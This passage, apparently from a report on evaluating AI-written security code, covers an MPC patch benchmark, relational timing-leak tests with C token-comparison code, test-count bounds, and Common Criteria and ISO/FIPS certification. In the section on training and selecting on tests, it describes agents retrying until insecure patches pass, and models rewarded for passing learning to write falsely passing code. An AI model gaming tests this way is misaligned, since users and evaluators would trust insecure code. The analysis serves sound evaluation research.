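OpenAI's o3 solved this one, so models can exploit a weakness that requires two outputs. AICrypto doesn't test whether the code models write for other people avoids such weaknesses.

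### Patches to secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A common method splits each input into random shares. For example, a salary of 120,000 could be split into 734,512 and 385,488, which add up to 1,120,000, or 120,000 modulo 1,000,000. Either share alone is consistent with any salary. The parties calculate with the shares and reveal only the final result.

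*MPC-Patch-Bench* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) tests whether models can repair this kind of software. Its 205 tasks were drawn from 7,305 pull requests in five libraries. SWE-bench's selection rules would have left only 42 tasks, so a human expert and an AI agent wrote the missing descriptions and tests for the other 163.

A patch first has to pass functional tests like those in SWE-bench. Two further checks follow:

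- **Dynamic check:** The software runs the secure protocol and an ordinary, unprotected version of the same calculation, and compares the results. The inputs include boundary values such as 0, −1 and the largest integer. The results must agree within a tight tolerance, for example 0.005, because secure protocols often round numbers.
- **Static check:** A scanner searches the source code for risky patterns. These include revealing a secret value inside a loop, using a random number generator unsuitable for cryptography, and converting values between private and public types without authorisation.

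Eight models attempted the tasks. The three with the most functional passes were:

| Model | Passed functional tests | Also passed both checks | Share of functional passes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 (22.9%) | 33 (16.1%) | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 (21.0%) | 35 (17.1%) | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 (19.5%) | 24 (11.7%) | 40% |

The checks rejected 30 patches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 24 because of the pattern rules and 6 because of inaccurate results.

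Neither check tests non-interference. The dynamic check gives both versions the same inputs, so it tests agreement with a reference, which is a trace property. A patch that sent every salary to every party and then returned the correct total would pass the dynamic check. The static check might catch that patch, but only if the code matched one of its patterns.

The patterns can also flag code that does what it should. Zhang and colleagues describe a critical leak in a function called `decrypt_model`, which goes through a model's parameters and reveals each one. But that is presumably the function's purpose, and whether it is a leak depends on who may call the function. The rejection rates therefore count rule violations and inaccurate results, not confirmed leaks.

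A relational check would have to compare the messages as well as the result. Suppose three parties add up their salaries and the first earns 50,000. The tester runs the protocol with the other two salaries set to 60,000 and 40,000, then to 30,000 and 70,000. The total is 150,000 both times, so everything the first party receives should have the same distribution. Because the shares are random, the tester needs many runs with each pair of salaries to compare the distributions.

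### A measurement that compared runs

A direct measurement exists, but it dates from August 2023. *ZeroLeak* had GPT-4 write the standard cipher AES-128 in C, then checked the code with Microwalk. Microwalk runs a program on many random inputs and records every branch it takes and every memory address it uses (*MammothDP*, 2026). If the records are identical, an attacker who sees only branches and addresses cannot tell the inputs apart. If they differ, Microwalk reports the line responsible and inputs that trigger the leak.

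It found leaks on 11 lines of the encryption functions and 18 lines of the decryption functions. The code used secret data to choose which table entries to read, and an attacker could learn that data from the processor's cache. The researchers had told GPT-4 that they would fill in some of the tables themselves, so their instructions may have encouraged this design. When they gave the model the results, it removed every leak from four of the functions.

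*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a similar repair system, in which Microwalk, a tool that compares runs, locates a leak and a model revises the code until the leak is effectively gone. Models can evidently remove such leaks when a tool of this kind locates them.

A limited search of computer-science preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that ran a constant-time checker or a relational fuzzer on newly written AI code, or that measured a timing leak introduced by an AI-written repair. The search did not cover the main preprint archive for cryptography, so such studies may exist. The tools are available, and Adjonyo and colleagues ran several of them on candidate signature software in 2025.

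The GPT-4 and Django cases show that models sometimes write code with relational leaks, but without such studies, nobody can say how often current models do.

### A relational test for a token check

Researchers could start to fill this gap with small tasks. Suppose a model has to write a C function that checks a 32-character access token, made of the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f. An obvious solution stops at the first wrong character:

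```c
int check_token(const char *stored, const char *supplied, size_t n) {
    if (n != 32) return 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 32; i++)
        if (stored[i] != supplied[i]) return 0;
    return 1;
}
```

A safer solution replaces the last three lines of the body:

```c
    unsigned char diff = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 32; i++)
        diff |= stored[i] ^ supplied[i];
    return diff == 0;
```

`^` gives zero only if two characters match, and `|=` records any mismatch, so the loop runs 32 times no matter where the tokens differ.

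The stored token is secret, and the supplied token and its length `n` are public. The function is allowed to reveal whether the tokens match. As with the PIN checker, every rejection of a given supplied token must look the same, whatever the stored token is.

**Paired inputs.** The test runs each of 20 supplied tokens against 64 stored tokens. Of these, 32 are near misses, which differ from the supplied token at a single position, a different one each time. The test includes them because two random stored tokens would make the first function stop at different places only about 12% of the time. The other 32 are random, in case a leak depends on the number of mismatches.

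Five more supplied tokens have the wrong length, and each is paired with 64 random stored tokens. The wrong-length tokens are needed because a tool that runs code can find a leak only in the parts that run.

The test records the sequence of branches and memory accesses in the compiled function. It has to use compiled code because compilers can undo constant-time code, a problem discussed in *Breaking Bad* (2024). The test stores each memory position relative to the start of its token, since absolute addresses may change between runs.

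An instruction count would be a weaker choice than the full sequence. If a function branched at every mismatch to add one to a counter, its instruction count could be the same for all 32 near misses, but the branch would appear at a different point in each sequence.

**Pass rule.** The solution must pass its functional tests, and the records for each supplied token must be identical:

```python
for supplied in supplied_tokens:
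    stored_tokens = choose_64_wrong_tokens(supplied)
    first = record(stored_tokens[0], supplied)
    for stored in stored_tokens[1:]:
        assert record(stored, supplied) == first
```

This takes 1,600 runs and 1,575 comparisons. A solution fails if any comparison shows a difference, and a pass means only that none appeared for the inputs tried. Before using the task, its designers should check that the early-exit function fails and the safer one passes.

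The function is deterministic and the records are exact, so repeating the test should give the same verdict. A test that used a clock would be subject to measurement noise, so it would report some leaks that don't exist and miss some that do.

Larger timing leaks are much easier to detect. In the discussion of Paglierani's report, a Django contributor timed logins for every five-letter username made from the letters a to f. Five requests per name were enough to identify the real account, because its replies took 2 to 10 times as long. That leak came from a slow hash function. A token comparison takes far less time, so stopping it early creates a much smaller timing difference.

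Suppose guesses wrong only in the last character take 20 nanoseconds longer than guesses wrong only in the first, and the standard deviation within each group is 500 nanoseconds. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate and 1,000 runs per group would detect the leak only about 5% of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 18,600 runs per group. At the same false-alarm rate, a model that safely solved all 200 such tasks in a benchmark would still fail two on average.

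Rerunning failed tests, a common way to deal with unreliable ones, makes this worse. If each attempt detects the leak 90% of the time, a leaky function has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The designers therefore need to fix the number of measurements in advance. They should also mix the two groups in random order, because otherwise a processor slowdown halfway through could look like a leak.

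Another participant in the Django discussion recommended the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, because response times don't follow a normal distribution. The test can detect differences that leave the average unchanged, but it can still produce false positives and false negatives.

Recorded branches and addresses are therefore a better basis for a pass rule than timing. Measuring timing separately is still useful, because an instruction whose speed depends on secret data can leak that data without changing the branches or addresses.

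## What a pass rate supports about a model, a patch and an attacker

A function that passes the relational test for access tokens has shown no difference in 1,575 comparisons. Whether that is enough to certify the function depends on what the certificate claims. People use test results to support at least three different claims:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What a benchmark pass rate adds |
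|---|---|---|
| This model usually writes secure code | Security tests on a sample of similar tasks | A direct estimate, if the benchmark includes security tests |
| This patch is secure | Tests, review or proof of the patch itself | A starting estimate, before anyone examines the patch |
| This patch withstands someone searching for a flaw | A serious search that failed, or a proof with stated assumptions | Very little |

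A pass rate averages over many programs, so it bears most directly on the claim about the model. The tests still have to include attacks, because on Last Secure Code Benchmark the least secure of six models ranked first on functional tests alone.

The estimate also has a margin of error. Claude Fable 5 passed both functional and security tests on 113 of that benchmark's 450 tasks, or 25.1%. If the tasks were independent, the 95% margin would be about 4 percentage points. But the tasks come from only 150 vulnerabilities, and if a model tends to do equally well on all three tasks for the same vulnerability, the margin is closer to 7 points, so a two-point difference between models would be weak evidence that one is better.

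A model's record gives a first estimate of whether a single patch is secure, and tests on the patch can improve that estimate a great deal. In AuraForge's comparison of test suites, 635 of 2,450 solutions were secure, so a solution picked at random had a 26% chance of being secure. 617 of the secure solutions and 25 of the vulnerable ones passed AuraForge's suites, so a solution that passed had a 96% chance of being secure.

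The chance that a passing solution is secure depends partly on how often the model writes secure code. If only 5% of a model's solutions were secure and the suites made errors at the same rates, a passing solution would have a 79% chance of being secure. "Secure" here means free of one named vulnerability, so neither figure measures security against an attacker who looks for a different one.

### How many tests a rare fault can survive

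Suppose a program misbehaves on a share ε of the inputs that a tester might draw. One random input misses the fault with probability 1 − ε, so k independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − ε)ᵏ

Amrollahi and colleagues use this formula to show how easily random tests miss rare bugs. With ε = 0.0001 and k = 1,000, the program passes every test about 90% of the time. The number of tests needed to catch a fault grows in proportion to its rarity:

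| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Chance of passing 1,000 random tests | Random tests needed for a 95% chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million |
| 1 in 2⁶⁴ | practically 100% | about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate of a program that has passed n tests. Setting (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − ε) ≈ −3. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so

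ε ≈ 3/n

If a program passes 1,000 random tests with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

The bound is weak when there are few tests. Last Secure Code Benchmark has about seven security tests per vulnerability. If these were random attacks, passing all seven would still be compatible with about 35% of such attacks succeeding (using the full formula, because the approximation 3/n is too rough for so few tests). But experts designed each set of tests to target one known vulnerability, so the tests are much better evidence about that vulnerability than seven random attacks would be.

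Amrollahi and colleagues concede the same point about benchmarks in general. Their formula assumes independent random tests, but tests written for known kinds of bug can catch those bugs far more often than random tests would.

The 3/n bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a log that adds a record in one step and updates its index in another. If the power fails between the two steps, the index is wrong. A test suite that always lets the program finish never draws this case, so ε is 0 for that suite and a million passes would not reveal the fault.

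### Inputs that an attacker chooses

In Java, 64-bit whole numbers run from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1. The absolute value of −2⁶³ is too large by one to fit, so Java's `Math.abs` returns −2⁶³ unchanged. Suppose a service assigns each request to one of 1,000 queues by calculating `Math.abs(id) % 1000`. The result is between 0 and 999 for every `id` except −2⁶³, which gives −808, and the program fails when it looks for a queue with that number.

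At a million random tests per second, a tester would need about 1.75 million years for a 95% chance of finding the fault in the last row of the table. An attacker who has read the code or knows this quirk of Java can trigger the fault with one request.

The failure rate on random inputs is therefore a poor guide to security, which depends on how hard it is for an attacker to find a single bad input. Testers can choose their inputs too, and an experienced one would try −2⁶³ early on, because faults often occur at the ends of a range. But an attacker can still succeed with any one bad input that the tester overlooked.

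Evidence that a patch withstands attack has to come from a search for flaws, and its strength depends on who searched, how long they spent and how well they knew the code. PatchBench's fuzzers ran a limited search of this kind, starting from a known exploit. Finding no flaws this way is weaker evidence than a skilled person finding none after reading the patch.

### Counting pairs of runs

The same arithmetic applies to relational tests if each draw is a pair of runs with the same public input and different secrets. If an observer can tell the runs apart in a share δ of such pairs, the probability that none of n independent pairs reveals the leak is (1 − δ)ⁿ. If all n pairs show no difference, δ is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence.

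Pairs that share runs are not independent, and treating them as independent can make a test look far stronger than it is. Suppose one secret in 10,000 makes a program reply differently. A tester runs the program on 1,000 random secrets with the same public input, then compares all 499,500 pairs. If those pairs were independent, the tester would be practically certain to find the leak. But the tester misses it whenever the 1,000 secrets include none of the rare ones, which happens about 90% of the time. A tester who split the same runs into 500 separate pairs would also miss the leak about 90% of the time, so the extra comparisons add almost nothing here.

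The 3/n bound doesn't apply to the token test, because the test's designers choose half of the stored tokens instead of drawing them at random. A pass therefore gives no upper limit on how often some other kind of leak might appear.

An attacker looking for a leak can choose the public input, but usually not the secret. Suppose a program leaks on one public input in 1,000, and on that input 18% of random pairs of secrets produce an observable difference. A test that picks the public input and the pair of secrets at random then exposes the leak with probability 0.00018, so 1,000 such tests miss it about 84% of the time. An attacker who knows which input leaks can send it every time.

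A leak that appears only for rare secrets is less useful to an attacker, because most victims don't have such a secret. But anyone who can send the bad `id` can make the queue service fail.

### Training and selecting on the tests

All of these formulas assume that the tests had no influence on the program. Retries, such as rerunning a failed timing test, break that assumption. Suppose an agent can write only insecure patches for some tasks, and each patch has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If the agent can make 20 independent attempts and submit the first that passes, it will submit a passing but insecure patch for 64% of these tasks.

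Choosing among models has a similar effect. Suppose ten equally good models would each pass 25% of tasks in the long run. If each attempts 150 tasks and their results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 30% on average. A company that picks the winner and quotes its score is quoting some luck as well. (In practice the models attempt the same tasks, so their scores tend to move together and the effect is smaller.)

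Training on test results could do more damage, because it changes what the model writes. A test suite accepts all correct code and any incorrect code it fails to catch, and Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a model rewarded for passing may learn to write either. They call this a structural risk and don't measure it. They cite UTBoost, a 2025 project that added tests to SWE-bench and found 92 erroneous patches among those that had passed, with leaderboard scores inflated by 6 to 7 points. Training could reward false passes like these, but UTBoost's findings don't show that it has made them more common.

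BaxBench provides more direct evidence of what happens when a prompt tells a model what the tests target. The benchmark asks for complete web back ends and attacks them with real exploits, and one version of its prompt names the weaknesses that the tests check. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5. Naming the weaknesses raised the share of solutions that were both correct and secure from 56.1% to 68.6%, without any change to the model.

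Farinha ran the same comparison on 28 BaxBench tasks and searched the code for protections that no test checks. When the prompt named the tested weaknesses, none of the 28 programs limited how many requests a user could send, and none locked an account after repeated failed logins. When the prompt gave general security requirements instead, 16 programs limited requests and 5 locked accounts. Naming the weaknesses led the model to write more of the tested protections but did little for most of the untested ones. A model that learned the tests' targets in training might behave the same way, but this experiment changed only the prompt.

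Memorised fixes can also inflate a score, which is why PatchBench's designers rewrote the code around each vulnerability.

Testers can recover the 3/n bound by drawing new random tests after the patch is final. The bound then holds as long as nobody uses the results to choose among patches, or repairs the patch and counts the same tests again.

### Scoring the requirements that a program meets

Security tests look for a short list of weaknesses. BaxBench runs between one and four per task and covers 13 types in all. In October 2026 Farinha proposed reporting a second figure next to the test results, the share of applicable security requirements that a program satisfies:

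conformance = requirements satisfied / requirements that apply

Each requirement counted as satisfied would need a trace to the code that implements it.

The proposal came from an experiment in which a server picked requirements from a security manual and gave them to a model before it wrote code. With the requirements, the share of programs passing every security test on 59 DualGauge tasks rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. On 28 BaxBench tasks, 18 of 21 functionally correct programs resisted every exploit, compared with 17 of 26 without the requirements.

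But the share of programs that passed both functional and security tests did not rise significantly on either benchmark, partly because the stricter code failed functional tests written without the requirements in mind. One program rejected passwords shorter than eight characters, but BaxBench's functional test used `pass1`.

Tests can also fail to show that code meets a requirement. A DualGauge task asks for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, and one security test requests the 10¹⁵th. When the model was given the requirements, it set an upper limit, and its function rejected the request in 190 milliseconds. When it wasn't, its function ran until the test software stopped it after 60 seconds. The language model that judges the tests passed both functions.

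Farinha argues that stating the requirements makes failures easier to explain. Either the model failed to implement a requirement, the manual had no requirement for that weakness, or the test rejected code that met the requirement. For example, one BaxBench test sends a text pattern that takes extremely long to process. The program failed it, and none of the 41 requirements supplied for that task covered this weakness.

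Farinha counted comments in the code as evidence that tracing is feasible. In the BaxBench experiment, 27 of 28 programs cited requirements by their identifiers, 468 times in all. For 15 requirements that each correspond to a single protection, 192 of 202 citations were in programs that contained the protection. The count came from a text search, which can detect whether a protection is present but not whether it works.

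Nobody has yet built the evaluator that would judge whether a program satisfies each requirement. The plan is to use outside tools for requirements that can be checked by matching a pattern, and to have experts check the rest against a checklist. Farinha also wrote the manual and designed the server, and no specialist has reviewed the manual's content or checked that the server picks the right requirements. The planned study would instead draw its list from existing standards.

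Even with a good evaluator, a program could meet 40 of 41 requirements and be open to attack through the one it misses. Tracing requirements to code is also weak evidence for policies that can only be checked by comparing runs. For example, one of the manual's requirements is to send users only generic error messages. A reviewer can find the line that does this, but the program's response time could still reveal whether an account exists, as Django's did.

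### What Common Criteria certificates cover

Security certification long predates AI-written code, and its official documents describe what a certificate means in fairly modest terms. The best-known general scheme, set out in Common Criteria (2022), has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A developer writes down the product's security requirements, and independent evaluators examine the product against them. In April, the International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of these levels as standard 15408-5, with corrections and updated terminology (ISO, 2026).

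| Level | Official description | Attackers that the product should resist | Some of the evidence the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | None specified; a survey of vulnerabilities | Independent tests |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic | The developer's own tests, a basic design |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic | More complete test coverage |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic | The implementation of all security functions |
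| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Moderate | Semi-formal design descriptions |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High | A formal model of selected security policies |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High | Formal specification and high-level design |

A Common Criteria certificate at EAL2 or above includes a claim that the product resists attackers of a stated strength, which a benchmark pass rate doesn't. Evaluators support that claim with their own vulnerability analysis as well as tests. The levels also cover things that no test of the program could settle, such as how the developer controls changes and delivers the product.

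EAL6 and EAL7 require a formal model only of *selected* policies. If non-interference is one of them, the model has to cover relations between executions. But a product could reach the same level without any formal treatment of leaks if the developer selects only an access rule, which is a trace property.

EAL7 requires formal presentations of the specification and the high-level design, but even this level does not require the machine-checked proof about the code that people who favour proof have in mind. The seL4 proofs go further because they extend to the C code. Common Criteria describes EAL7 as practical only for products with a narrow security function, and EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line.

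### Certifying cryptographic hardware and software by comparing runs

ISO/IEC 17825 (second edition, ISO, 2024) sets out tests for leaks across runs of cryptographic modules, the devices or software that hold keys and encrypt data. The tests look for statistical signs that running time, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions depend on a secret. A module can fail even if nobody recovers the key.

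The timing test has two stages:

1. The laboratory keeps the input text fixed and measures running times with several different secrets. If the times depend on the secret, the module fails.
2. It then keeps the secret fixed and varies the text. If the times depend on the text, the module also fails.

The first stage is a relational test for non-interference that treats running time as the public output. The second is stricter than non-interference if the text is public, because it can fail a module whose speed depends only on public data. The laboratory compares variances as well as means, since a secret could make running times more variable without changing their mean. The verdict depends on a threshold for statistical significance and on the number of measurements, as it does when dudect uses Welch's t-test.

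A module can also pass when the laboratory has measured very little. It passes if the laboratory can't measure a side channel and gives an accepted reason, or if the module limits how often anyone can repeat an operation and the test can't continue. That limit may well stop an attacker too, but the module then passes because of the limit, not because the laboratory found that it doesn't leak.

The laboratory works only with the module's external inputs and outputs, so the ISO standard offers low to medium assurance and describes a high level as "not reachable". Attackers with better equipment or more measurements may succeed against a module that passed, and the required tests don't cover more sophisticated attacks. ISO also states that no standardised testing programme can guarantee complete protection.

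The tests apply to modules at the top two of the four security levels in another standard, ISO/IEC 19790. The United States and Canada use that standard in their certification programme, FIPS 140-3. Accredited laboratories test each module, and the two governments review the results and issue the certificate.

However, for FIPS 140-3, the US standards agency NIST replaces the side-channel rules in ISO/IEC 19790 with its own list of approved test metrics (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Standards*). *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2021) is a revision of that list, which NIST still classed as a draft in January 2026. NIST's log of changes to the programme's guidance, *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, has no entry on side-channel tests for 2026 up to 20 November. A FIPS 140-3 certificate alone is therefore not evidence that a laboratory compared runs to look for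 leaks. A buyer who needs that evidence has to check which tests the laboratory ran.
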